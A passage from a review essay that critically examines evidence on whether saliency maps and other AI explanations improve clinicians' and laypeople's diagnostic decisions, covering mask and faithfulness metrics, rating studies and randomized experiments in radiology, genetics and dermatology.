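where p is the fraction of cases in which the AI is right, a is the rate of accepting right advice and r is the rate of rejecting wrong advice. Here are invented figures for the AI's answer alone and with two kinds of map:

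| | Accept right advice | Reject wrong advice | Accuracy if the AI is right in 80% of cases | Accuracy if the AI is right in 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer only | 95% | 30% | 82.0% | 69.0% |
| With a persuasive map | 98% | 20% | 82.4% | 66.8% |
| With a discriminating map | 94% | 50% | 85.2% | 76.4% |

The persuasive map makes clinicians more likely to accept any answer. With the same effect on clinicians, it produces a small gain when the AI is right in 80% of cases but does harm when the AI is right in 60%, and the break-even point is about 77%. The discriminating map makes clinicians slightly less likely to accept right answers but much more likely to reject wrong ones, so it helps unless the AI is right in more than about 95% of cases.

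Even the small gain in accuracy at 80% may not be a benefit. With the persuasive map, clinicians reject 1.6 right answers per 100 patients instead of 4, but accept 16 wrong ones instead of 14. If accepting a wrong answer is more than 1.2 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the map does more harm than good even though it raises accuracy.

Neither mask agreement nor faithfulness scores include any of these rates. A persuasive map could score very well against expert outlines by highlighting the lesion on every film. A study that includes many AI errors, to have enough to analyse, may find that a map does harm even though it would help slightly in a clinic where the AI is usually right. Studies should therefore report the two rates separately.

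### What an explanation can add to a decision

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses decision theory to define the value of an explanation. The definition starts with an unknown state of the world, a set of possible actions, and a utility for each action in each state. The value of a piece of information is how much it raises the average utility of an ideal decision-maker, who knows all the relevant probabilities and always chooses the best action.

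In their medical example, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy. The utility is 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for a biopsy of a healthy patient, and 0.5 for no biopsy. Suppose 40 of 100 patients have the disease. With no other information, the best policy is to biopsy nobody, for an average utility of 0.5. Now suppose a sign on the X-ray divides the patients into 50 with a 70% chance of disease and 50 with a 10% chance. Biopsying only the first group raises the average to 0.6, so the sign is worth 0.1. A weaker sign that divided them into groups with chances of 45% and 35% would be worth nothing, because the best policy would still be to biopsy nobody. Pointing out the stronger sign would also add nothing if the physician had already noticed it.

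Software computes a heatmap from the image and the AI's prediction, so the heatmap can't add any information about the patient beyond what those two contain. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker who already has both gains nothing from the explanation. A heatmap can help real doctors only because they don't use all the information in the image and the prediction. For example, they may overlook a faint opacity or not know when the classifier tends to fail.

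The framework therefore distinguishes a doctor's possible gain from her actual gain. The theoretic value is how much better the best achievable decisions are with the image than without it, and it is the same for every saliency method. The human-complementary value is the part of this that doctors' unaided decisions don't already capture. If it is small, no map can improve decisions much, and researchers can check this by first testing doctors without maps. The behavioural value, which is what usefulness means here, is the measured difference between people's decisions with the explanation and their decisions with the same AI output alone.

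Guo and colleagues applied this to a large public collection of hospital records and chest X-rays. The theoretic value was about 0.12, or roughly a quarter of what a decision-maker could achieve without looking at the individual patient. On their own, LIME and SHAP maps carried less information about the disease than explanations that showed a similar case, and none of the explanations added much to the human decisions. But the human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which would mean that the radiologists' decisions contained almost no useful information. That is hard to believe. Guo and colleagues used a set of rules to infer the decisions from written radiology reports, rather than using real biopsy decisions, and this probably lost much of what the radiologists knew. The software also sorted the images and explanations into clusters before the analysis, which may have removed details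 that a reader would notice.

Their reanalysis of two older experiments with text is firmer evidence, because it uses decisions that people actually made. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Heatmaps over the words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), but heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10), so most of the benefit apparently didn't depend on which words were highlighted. In the other, participants judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. The explanations offered almost no information that participants weren't already using, so the framework would have predicted the failure.

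An explanation could instead focus on what the person is likely to have missed. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapted SHAP to highlight the features that make the AI's prediction informative beyond the human's own judgment. In a crowdsourced experiment, people who saw this explanation together with an ordinary SHAP explanation reduced their errors more than people who saw only the ordinary one or none. Neither a mask test nor a removal test would detect this advantage, because their scores don't depend on what the reader already knows.

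### Whether metric scores predict how people perform

Nguyen and colleagues tested mask agreement directly. They showed 320 lay participants photographs with a classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants saw nothing else. The others also saw one kind of explanation: a Grad-CAM map, an Extremal Perturbation map, a map of the most conspicuous object made without reference to the classifier, or the three most similar training images. Each participant judged 30 test images, either of everyday things or of dogs that they had to identify by breed.

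For each photograph, the researchers then scored the map against a box drawn by a person and compared that score with the accuracy of the participants who had seen the map. The scores were the pointing game, IoU, and whether a box around the hot area had an IoU above 0.5 with the human box. For Grad-CAM on everyday photographs, the correlations with accuracy were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.15. All the other correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. People often made the right decision when the map had located the object poorly.

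Two features of the design limit this result. As few as two people saw each map of each photograph, so the accuracy figures for single images are very noisy, which pushes correlations towards zero. The analysis also used only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, so it tested whether well-placed maps make people accept right answers but could not show whether they help people catch wrong ones.

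In the same experiment, the results also depended on the mix of cases. The classifier was right on only a third of the test images, because the researchers had included many that it got wrong, some of them photographs altered slightly to fool it. On this mix of everyday photographs, participants were right 72.6% of the time with Grad-CAM and 72.4% with only the confidence score. When the researchers left out the altered photographs and weighted the rest by how often such cases normally occur, accuracy was 84.8% with the confidence score alone and up to 88.8% with a heatmap. The program that ignored the classifier did about as well as the real saliency methods, so much of this gain can't have come from information about the model. On the dog breeds, which most participants didn't know, accuracy was significantly lower with Extremal Perturbation (56.7%) than with the confidence score alone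 (61.7%).

Colin and colleagues tested faithfulness with a different task. Their participants, 1,150 online workers, had to learn to predict a classifier's answers, right or wrong. In each of three rounds, they studied five images with the classifier's answers, with or without saliency maps, and then predicted its answers for seven new images without maps. Hiding the maps during the test prevented participants from reading the answers off them. A method's usefulness was its participants' accuracy divided by that of a group trained without maps, so 1 means no benefit.

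The tasks involved huskies and wolves, leaves from two plant families, and two species of fox. These are the results for four of the six methods:

| Method | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

The classifier in the husky task had a deliberately planted fault. It had learned to use the background, such as snow, instead of the animal. By the third round, participants who had trained with Grad-CAM predicted the classifier's answers correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those who had trained without maps. A map that highlights the snow would score badly against an outline of the animal, but people learned from it what the classifier was doing, which is the combination in the top right cell of the table.

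Colin and colleagues compared these results with a deletion-based faithfulness score and found a weak and possibly negative relation. In the two tasks where maps helped, the least useful methods were among the most faithful by this measure. This evidence is only suggestive. With only six methods per task, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The deletion score is also an unreliable measure of faithfulness, so the result may partly reflect a bad metric rather than the irrelevance of faithfulness.

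Their explanation for the failure on foxes, which is more relevant to medicine, is that a saliency map shows where the important pixels are but not what the classifier found there. Knowing that the classifier used the ears doesn't help if the two species differ in the shape of their ears. Across the three tasks, maps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike. Many diagnoses on a chest X-ray pose the same problem, because pneumonia, collapsed lung and fluid can all produce a pale area in the same place.

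*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) set the faithfulness of its explanations in advance, so it did not have to measure it. The experiment gave 200 people explanations of a simulated AI that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct, and asked them to predict the AI's decisions. The data were artificial time series, so prior knowledge did not help. Only some of the differences in correctness affected how well people understood the AI. A modest improvement in a faithfulness score may therefore make no difference to a reader, even when the score is accurate.

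*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps and states that both fidelity metrics and similarity to areas chosen by people typically diverge from the results with users. This statement adds little independent support because it rests on six publications, including the experiments by Nguyen et al. and Colin et al. The review also found that maps usually helped people judge the AI, for example by predicting its answers, only where the AI was wrong, but usually helped people classify the image themselves only where the AI was right. The second pattern is the one that matters for diagnosis, and a persuasive map would produce it.

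User ratings can't replace measuring performance. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that almost any explanation, even an incorrect one, will satisfy users more than none. Automated metrics don't reliably predict user ratings. Counterfactual explanations describe how an input would have to change to get a different output. For these, *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) reports only weak correlations between metrics and ratings, and combining several metrics did not reliably improve the predictions.

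### How far this carries over to clinicians

Most participants in these experiments were laypeople, so the correlations shouldn't be assumed to hold for radiologists. Nguyen and colleagues repeated part of their study with 11 experts, but these were machine-learning researchers, and the repeat compared Grad-CAM with similar images without testing the metrics again. The photographs also showed an obvious object, whereas a heatmap on an X-ray might help by drawing attention to a small nodule that the doctor had overlooked. Accurate location could matter much more for that purpose than it did for photographs of animals. Still, these experiments give no reason to assume that mask or removal scores would predict how well doctors decide, so anyone relying on the scores for that purpose would need to show that they do.

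*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) is the closest clinical test. Its participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each read 80 films with a suggested finding from an AI that was right 70% of the time. For 20 films they saw only the suggestion, and for the rest they also saw a Grad-CAM map, a written explanation, or both. Three experienced radiologists had rated how clinically correct the content of each explanation was, on a scale from 1 to 7. This rating comes nearest to plausibility as an expert would judge it, though it is not a mask score or a measure of faithfulness.

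Over all the films, the four conditions did not differ significantly. Highly rated explanations helped participants when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong, and poorly rated ones did the reverse. With saliency maps, accuracy was 4.9% lower when a highly rated map came with a wrong suggestion or a poorly rated map came with a correct one. In the other cases, the map and text together improved accuracy by 6.3% over the suggestion alone and by 4.5% over the map alone, so the map alone improved it by only about 1.8% over the suggestion.

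These results suggest that if a developer made every heatmap look more clinically correct without changing the classifier, doctors would do better on the films the classifier had read correctly and worse on the ones it had misread.

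## What clinicians say about the maps, and what they understand

Kayser and colleagues measured the decisions that doctors made with each explanation. In many other studies, researchers ask clinicians for opinions instead, such as how clear a heatmap is or whether it makes the AI seem more trustworthy. Researchers often don't collect even those. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) cites a review of 512 articles on explainable AI, in which almost 60% had no evaluation and only 8% had a qualitative evaluation with subject experts.

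### A review of 51 studies

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies, found by searching five databases, in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. The studies were published up to November 2025, 23 of them in 2025. In 37 of the studies, the explanations were "attribution-based", a category made up mostly of saliency maps. The median number of evaluators was 10, and the review rates about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias.

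The table shows the results of the studies that measured each outcome directly, for example with a rating scale.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 (76%) | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 (73%) | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Actionability (whether the explanation can guide what the clinician does) | 22 | 20 (91%) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety (whether it reduces over-reliance) | 6 | 2 (33%) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

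Both studies with positive safety results tested designs meant to make clinicians think again. One showed them similar past cases, and the other gave them evidence for and against a diagnosis. None of the six studies reported a clear safety benefit from an ordinary heatmap.

Six studies are too few for a reliable percentage, and the higher figures are easy to misread. Twenty of the studies in the review had no comparison condition, so a high score for clarity can count as a positive result even though nobody saw the AI's answer without the explanation. An increase in trust also counts as positive whether or not the trust is warranted, so a heatmap that made doctors trust a bad classifier would improve the figure for trust and worsen the one for safety.

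### Errors in the review's counts

The review's four study-design categories add up to 52 studies rather than 51, as do its three risk ratings. One study was presumably counted twice, which barely changes the percentages.

A more serious problem is that the largest study in the review, by Mertes, Huber and colleagues, tested 118 people without medical expertise. The review reports this, although its inclusion criteria require health professionals, and still counts them among its 861 clinicians, of whom they make up 14%. The study also provides what the review calls the strongest evidence for counterfactual explanations, which in this case were altered images. Participants trusted these images more than saliency maps and were more satisfied with them, but radiologists might respond differently.

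Ud Din and colleagues rated every study with fewer than 10 evaluators as high risk, however good its design, so the 60% partly reflects small panels. One of the eight low-risk studies was purely an opinion survey, so a low-risk rating doesn't mean that a study measured decisions.

The perfect record for actionability also depends on which studies the review counted. Its text describes a prostate MRI study in which radiologists saw no clinical utility in saliency maps, but its table doesn't list that study under actionability. For diagnostic decisions, the review counts 23 of 34 studies as positive, but it includes studies that compared explained AI with no AI, as well as those that compared it with unexplained AI. One of its positive examples is an experiment in which the AI's answer improved neurosurgeons' accuracy but the heatmap didn't significantly increase it further.

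One of the two negative safety results is probably misreported too. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, studied explanations of an AI that predicted whether COVID-19 patients needed hospital admission. According to the review, clinicians complied with the AI 86% of the time even on deliberately misclassified cases. A thesis by Orlowska on what appears to be the same study gives 86% as the overall rate, with only half of the predictions correct. The result is still worrying, because even if clinicians accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones to reach 86% overall.

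### Favourable and unfavourable ratings

In the largest survey of clinicians covered by Ud Din and colleagues' review, Karagoz, van Kollenburg and colleagues asked 97 clinicians about explanations of chest X-ray diagnoses. Ud Din and colleagues report high ratings for understanding and trust. They describe the explanations as Grad-CAM heatmaps, but their table of methods lists the survey under LIME and SHAP. The survey did not test whether the explanations changed anyone's diagnosis.

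Radiologists were less impressed by the maps in *Why Are Explainable AI Methods for Prostate Lesion Detection Rated Poorly by Radiologists?* (Gulum, Trombley and colleagues, 2024). Ten radiologists with 6 to 20 years of experience each examined 20 MRI images with a saliency map and five without. They decided whether a lesion was present and rated the maps from 1 to 5. The methods used to produce the maps included Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM.

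According to Ud Din and colleagues, the radiologists rated the maps poorly on every dimension, mainly because the maps located lesions inaccurately. Gulum and colleagues summarise their results more mildly, saying that perceived usefulness varied, that some methods were rated poorly, and that explanations improved performance by up to 20%. That improvement is uncertain because each radiologist saw only four images with each kind of map, which gave 40 readings per method.

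The ratings are hard to interpret because Gulum and colleagues withheld the model's classification from the radiologists to avoid bias. The questionnaire still asked whether each map helped to explain the classification, justified it and inspired confidence in it, which the radiologists could hardly judge without seeing the classification.

*Evaluating Uncertainty-Based Deep Learning Explanations for Prostate Lesion Detection* (Trombley, Gulum and colleagues, 2022) also reports an improvement of up to 20%, this time from explanations that show their own uncertainty. The two papers have the same six authors and may share some data, but the review counts them as separate studies.

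Ud Din and colleagues contrast these results with a concept-based explanation, which describes the model's reasoning in terms clinicians already use. Hamm, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Explainable Deep Learning Model Informs Prostate Cancer Diagnosis at MRI*, built a model that justifies its classification with features from PI-RADS, the standard system for scoring prostate lesions on MRI. According to the review, the seven radiologists who tried it gave favourable ratings for understanding and trust.

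This contrast is too weak to support the review's conclusion from it that the type of explanation matters at least as much as whether there is one. The studies used different models and different radiologists, and one withheld the AI's answer. Hamm and colleagues' study also didn't test concepts alone, since the review lists Grad-CAM among the study's methods. A PI-RADS feature is plausibly easier for a radiologist to evaluate than a red patch, but showing this would require the same radiologists to judge both kinds of explanation for the same predictions.

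### Seven radiologists who distrusted an accurate model

*Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues, 2025) combined ratings with a mask test and a removal test. The study's network classified MRI images as healthy or affected by distal myopathy, a group of genetic muscle disorders, with about 95% accuracy. The network's saliency maps came from a component that weights local detail by its relevance to the whole image.

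A senior radiologist outlined the affected areas on five images. On average, 30% of the heat fell inside these outlines (range 6% to 80%). Seven other radiologists, mostly residents and clinical researchers, then outlined the affected areas on the same images. Between 48% and 97% of the area each of them marked lay inside the senior radiologist's outlines.

The seven also rated the maps, and none agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas. They complained that the maps highlighted areas outside the relevant anatomy, lacked the expected symmetry between the two sides of the body, and had a colour scale that seemed misaligned. They complained of stray highlights and incomplete coverage even in the map with 80% of its heat in the right place. A few comments were more favourable, including some that a map helped by identifying the healthier part of the muscle.

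Five of the seven radiologists said that they distrusted the classifier, and the other two tended to distrust it. The removal test suggests that they had good reason to distrust its maps. Blurring the pixels the maps ranked most important first affected the classifier's confidence almost exactly as much as blurring the least important first (an average difference of 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1). But if these radiologists had rejected the classifier's answers because its maps looked wrong, most of the answers they rejected would probably have been correct.

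The questionnaire makes it hard to tell which of these the radiologists meant. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues describe the scale as measuring trust in the model's interpretability, but its options refer to trusting or distrusting "the model". A better questionnaire would have separate questions about the answer and the map.

### Feeling that one understands

A clinician can find a heatmap clear and still misread it, so asking how clear it is will not reveal the mistake. A researcher could instead ask the doctor in the running example what the red patch over the lower right lung means. If she says the pneumonia is most severe there, she has misunderstood the map, which shows only where the image influenced the classifier's score.

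Wysocki, Mak and colleagues (2025), in *Translating the machine*, interviewed 27 clinicians about AI analyses of retinal scans used to check for eye damage from cancer drugs. A review by Ud Din and colleagues reports that these clinicians often overestimated their understanding of six types of output. The study's own summary doesn't include this result, and it describes rating scales rather than a comprehension test. The review also describes the participants as 27 ophthalmologists, but the study lists ten ophthalmic specialists, ten ophthalmic practitioners and seven oncologists.

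Wysocki and colleagues emphasise their findings on trust. Explanations increased trust when the AI's output simply matched expert opinion. In complex cases where the AI was wrong, experienced clinicians became less trusting, as they should have, while less experienced clinicians gave mixed responses. An average over all 27 would hide this difference. If the difference holds more widely, a heatmap tested only on senior specialists might look safer than it would be for junior staff, who may depend on it more.

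Adding detail can make an explanation harder to understand. In a breast cancer study by Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, which the review rates as low risk, 28 clinicians saw increasingly detailed explanations, first a confidence score, then the tumour's location, and finally an enhanced version of both. As the detail increased, they rated their understanding of the system lower, and their trust did not change significantly.

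### What ratings can establish

Ratings and comments are good evidence of whether people can read a map and what they object to. If a radiologist says a highlight crosses the boundary between two muscles, the developers can check the image, so one careful reader may be enough to find a fault. Interviews can also reveal needs that no score would show. The clinicians in Wysocki and colleagues' study, for example, agreed that they didn't know enough about working with AI and wanted more training.

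Clinicians disagree about the maps, which makes it harder to estimate how clinicians in general would rate one. Bergomi and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of clinicians with weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. No pair reached 0.4 for any of the three explanation methods. With a typical panel of 10, the average rating may depend a good deal on who took part.

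In the same study, ratings of understandability and actionability usually rose and fell together. This may be because people can't act on an explanation they don't understand. But the clinicians may also have used one overall impression to answer both questions, in which case the two ratings would not be independent evidence.

Some survey questions invite a favourable answer. *Explainable AI in Diagnostic Radiology for Neurological Disorders* gave doctors an overview of explainable AI and showed them Grad-CAM heatmaps of a brain tumour, then asked whether adding "explainability" to black-box models would build their confidence and make them feel more comfortable. A doctor who says yes likes the idea of an explanation, but may not be able to tell a faithful map from a misleading one.

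Doctors' ratings cannot establish that a heatmap improves decisions. A doctor may call a heatmap useful because it confirmed what she had already seen, or because it reassured her about a wrong answer.

### Gaps in the reporting

In *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts*, Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues survey 42 papers, published between 2018 and 2023, to see how researchers ask medical professionals to evaluate AI explanations. The papers cover all kinds of medical data, though images are common. In 24 of them, the medical professionals only gave opinions on the explanations and made no decisions about patients.

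Only two of the 42 papers compared AI with and without an explanation, the comparison needed to measure the explanation's usefulness. Sixteen assessed the explanation without a comparison, and 14 compared clinicians working unaided with clinicians who had both the AI and its explanation.

None of the researchers pre-registered their studies by publishing the planned outcomes and analysis in advance, so readers can't tell whether a team asked about ten qualities and emphasised the three with the best scores. Twenty-nine papers reported no statistical test. It was unclear in 29 papers whether the study took place online or in person, and 38 did not say whether participants were paid. In two papers, the evaluators were volunteers, and in one they received co-authorship, which could make them reluctant to criticise the system.

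Babakov and colleagues found that papers without a statistical test reported positive effects more often than papers with one (54% against 46%), but with so few papers, that gap could easily be due to chance. Among papers in which researchers compared their own new method with existing ones, 78% reported a positive effect, which is more telling.

### Preferences between pixels and regions

Most evidence on clinicians' preferences compares saliency maps with other kinds of explanation. In the review, five gastroenterologists preferred concept-based explanations to gradient-based maps. Clinicians in Bergomi and colleagues' study preferred SHAP in 58% of cases, but they were comparing it with a decision tree and a network of probabilities, so the result is little help in deciding how to display a map on an X-ray.

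There is much less evidence on pixel-level and region-based maps. The closest comparison is *Evaluating explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* by Ihongbe, Fouad and colleagues, in which medical professionals judged Grad-CAM and LIME explanations of pneumonia and COVID-19 diagnoses. LIME usually marks whole segments of an image, while Grad-CAM produces a smooth heatmap. Participants rated Grad-CAM higher than LIME for coherence and trust, though they had doubts about its clinical usability.

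Participants preferred Grad-CAM's heatmap to LIME's marked segments, but not necessarily because of the form of the display. The two methods can highlight different parts of the same X-ray, so participants may have preferred the regions Grad-CAM highlighted. Grad-CAM also uses a coarse grid, so it doesn't represent pixel-level maps well. The neurosurgeons in Jin and colleagues' first glioma study rated SmoothGrad, a pixel-level method, well above LIME and Grad-CAM, but they saw maps for only two patients.

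Ud Din and colleagues' review can't resolve this, because it classifies saliency methods by how they calculate importance, not by what the clinician sees. According to its table of methods, five of the 51 studies used both Grad-CAM and LIME, but the review doesn't report which the clinicians in those studies preferred. It includes one large study of outlines, in which 46 clinicians at six hospitals assessed explanations of fetal ultrasound scans. They found the explanations that marked anatomical structures useful in 72.4% of cases, but that figure doesn't show how they would have rated a heatmap of the same scans.

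Radiologists' general preferences don't clearly favour either pixel-level or region-level maps. Those in Gulum and colleagues' study wanted maps that were precise and resistant to noise. Averaging pixel scores over regions reduces noise, but the map is less precise if a region extends beyond the lesion. Radiologists in the myopathy study complained about highlights that were too broad.

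## Experiments that add a heatmap to the AI's answer

An experiment needs an AI-only arm to isolate the effect of a heatmap. In the running example, doctors in that arm would see the X-ray and "pneumonia, 0.82", but not the red patch over the lower right lung.

In 2024, Jin and colleagues tested 35 neurosurgeons on 25 MRI cases. The surgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's answer, and 88.5% with the answer and a SmoothGrad map. The answer alone raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points, or about 1.3 more correct diagnoses per surgeon over the 25 cases. Adding the map raised it by a further 0.8 points, or 0.2 diagnoses, which was not significant. Without the answer-only condition, the experiment would have suggested that explainable AI raises accuracy by 6.0 points.

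An AI-only arm removes the largest source of confusion, but the way researchers schedule the readings can introduce others:

| Comparison | What could change the result besides the map |
|---|---|
| Unaided, then AI with map, on the same images | The AI's answer, a second look at each image, practice |
| AI's answer, then answer with map, on the same images | A second look, practice |
| Both conditions for each reader, on the same images weeks apart, with half the readers starting with the map | Memory of the images, if the gap is too short |
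| Readers assigned at random to AI only or AI with map | Chance differences between the two groups |

The second look matters because a radiologist returning to a scan may notice a nodule even if nothing on the screen has changed. The gap of several weeks in the third design, called a washout, gives readers time to forget the images. Having half the readers start with the map spreads any effect of practice over both conditions.

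### A rise from 96.7% to 99.9%

In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Nady, Salem and colleagues (2026) report that three radiologists detected lung cancer on CT with 96.7% accuracy without the heatmap and 99.9% with it. The radiologists read the same scans both times, first without the heatmap.

The radiologists' accuracy could have risen without the heatmaps. The classifier was right on 99% of its test images, so a radiologist who adopted all its answers would have reached about 99% without looking at a map. Seeing each scan a second time could also have removed some errors. At 96.7% accuracy, the radiologists were getting only about one image in 30 wrong, so correcting a few mistakes would account for much of the rise.

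In the abstract, Nady and colleagues instead claim that explainable AI improves the results "by incorporating feedback from radiologists", which means that radiologists help to improve the system rather than being helped by it. Their image set is also very different from ordinary screening, where the great majority of scans show no cancer. They selected 30,020 images from 790 patients, and exactly half of the images were labelled as cancer.

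### Geneticists looking at faces

Clinical geneticists use photographs to help recognise genetic syndromes that produce characteristic facial features. Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, randomly assigned geneticists to an AI-only group or a group that also saw explanations. They analysed the answers of 18 people in the AI-only group and 13 in the explanation group.

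Each geneticist saw 18 photographs of children, three for each of five syndromes and three of unaffected children. For each one, they chose a diagnosis and rated their confidence, then saw the photograph again with the AI's probabilities and answered a second time. The explanation group also saw a DeepLIFT saliency map and relevance scores for the eyes, nose and mouth. The software calculated each relevance score by combining the pixel scores within that area. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was wrong on a third of them.

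Both groups had a second look, so the difference between their improvements is a fair measure of what the explanation added. These are the changes in accuracy from the first answer to the second, in percentage points:

| Photographs | AI only | AI with explanations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +5.6 | +3.1 | −2.5 |
| AI right | +19.0 | +14.6 | −4.4 |
| AI wrong | −21.3 | −20.5 | +0.8 |
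| Obvious facial features | +13.6 | +14.4 | +0.8 |
| Subtle facial features | −2.3 | −8.3 | −6.0 |

The explanation group improved slightly less overall, but the experiment was too small to estimate the effect precisely. The published standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −11.5 to +6.5 points for the overall difference, which is compatible with the explanation doing serious harm or giving a worthwhile benefit.

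The AI's errors affected accuracy much more than the explanations did. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by about 21 points in both groups, so about one correct first answer became wrong for every five such photographs. The explanation group lost almost as many correct answers as the AI-only group, so the accuracy figures do not support Sümer and colleagues' claim that the explanations prompted users to look critically at images the AI had got wrong.

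Sümer and colleagues infer a more critical attitude from participants' confidence ratings on a five-point scale. When the AI was right, confidence rose by 0.41 points with explanations and 0.30 without. When it was wrong, confidence fell by 0.15 with explanations and 0.06 without. Both changes are in the desirable direction, and lower confidence might lead a geneticist to order a genetic test before settling on a diagnosis. But the study groups these figures by whether the AI was right, whereas calibration depends on whether the geneticist was right. A geneticist who correctly overruled the AI and then felt less sure would count as an improvement in these averages, even though her confidence had moved the wrong way.

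Recruitment is another reason for caution. The researchers invited 124 geneticists; 28 completed the survey and eight completed part of it. If the longer survey with explanations put off busier or more sceptical people, the two groups might differ despite random assignment. The groups did report similar backgrounds, and most participants in each had over 10 years of experience.

Everyone in this trial's explanation group saw both a pixel-level explanation (a saliency map) and a region-based one (a region score), so the trial could not measure their separate effects. If the region score helped and the saliency map distracted, the two effects could have cancelled out.

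### Skin images and four kinds of AI output

The largest experiment with an AI-only arm concerns skin disease. *Nature Medicine* published it on 4 August 2026, and the preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), gives the results in detail. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the journal article by the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives the same main figures for laypeople as the preprint.

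The participants were 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians, who did different tasks. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of output:

- the AI's answer and its confidence, with nothing else (the AI-only arm, which the preprint calls "basic")
- the same with a Grad-CAM heatmap
- the same with three similar images that had the diagnosis the AI had chosen
- the same with a short written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images.

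GPT-4V received the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, and wrote reasons for it. Xu and colleagues ran the experiments between March and September 2024, so the text results come from a model that is now well out of date. Grad-CAM dates from 2016 but is still widely used, so the heatmap results are less outdated.

They also varied the order. Half of the groups diagnosed each image unaided and then again with the AI's output. The others saw the output from the start and then reconsidered with it hidden. Everyone therefore answered twice, and the effort was similar in both orders.

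### Laypeople and moles

The laypeople had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from an ordinary mole. After a short tutorial, each judged 12 images, of which the AI always got 10 right and two wrong. Their accuracy rose from 69.7% unaided to 75.8% with the AI. The table gives the change for each kind of output, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for the overall change.

| Output | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
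|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | +4.8 (2.3 to 7.3) | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With Grad-CAM | +5.4 (2.8 to 8.1) | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +6.3 (3.9 to 8.7) | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With text | +7.7 (5.3 to 10.1) | +13.4 | −21.1 |

None of the three explanations produced a significantly larger improvement than the AI's answer alone. The improvement was 0.7 points larger with Grad-CAM (interval −3.0 to 4.4, p = 0.73), 1.5 points larger with similar images (−1.9 to 5.0) and 2.9 points larger with text (p = 0.10). But every group's overall improvement was highly significant (p < 0.001), so a team that had tested only the Grad-CAM group, before and after, could truthfully have reported that people diagnosed melanoma significantly better with heatmaps.

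This estimate is much more precise than the one from the geneticists' trial. It suggests that Grad-CAM is unlikely to help laypeople much with this task, though a gain of 3 or 4 points is still possible.

Each output in the table helps more than the one above it when the AI is right and does more harm when the AI is wrong, as would happen if the outputs differed mainly in how persuasive they were. The gap between the two situations was significantly larger for text than for the answer alone (p = 0.03). For Grad-CAM, the gap was almost the same as for the answer alone (p = 0.78), so there is little sign that the heatmap either persuaded people or helped them spot errors.

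The mix of cases favours persuasive outputs. Copying the AI on every image would have given a score of 83.3%, compared with the 75.8% that participants achieved with its help, so anything that made them copy it more often raised their average. If the changes in the table stayed the same, text would be no better than the answer alone once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%.

Xu and colleagues also asked three dermatologists to rate the correctness and informativeness of each explanation. Kayser and colleagues had found that highly rated explanations misled doctors when the AI was wrong, but the estimates for Grad-CAM in the skin experiment suggest the opposite. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell about 8 points less with highly rated heatmaps than with poorly rated ones. This figure combines several imprecise estimates from the statistical model, and the highly and poorly rated heatmaps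 belonged to different images, which may have differed in difficulty. The result is too uncertain to overturn the earlier finding, but it is a reason not to treat that finding as established for heatmaps in general.

### Physicians and rashes

The physicians had a much harder task, entering up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images without a list of options. Most of the images showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease, or a skin lymphoma. The AI was right in about 79% of cases.

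Without AI help, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time. Seeing only the AI's answer raised this by 25.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 16.8 to 34.9), the largest improvement of the four outputs. Text gave the smallest improvement, at 17.7 points. The Grad-CAM heatmap fell between the two, so on average physicians who saw it improved less than those who saw only the answer.

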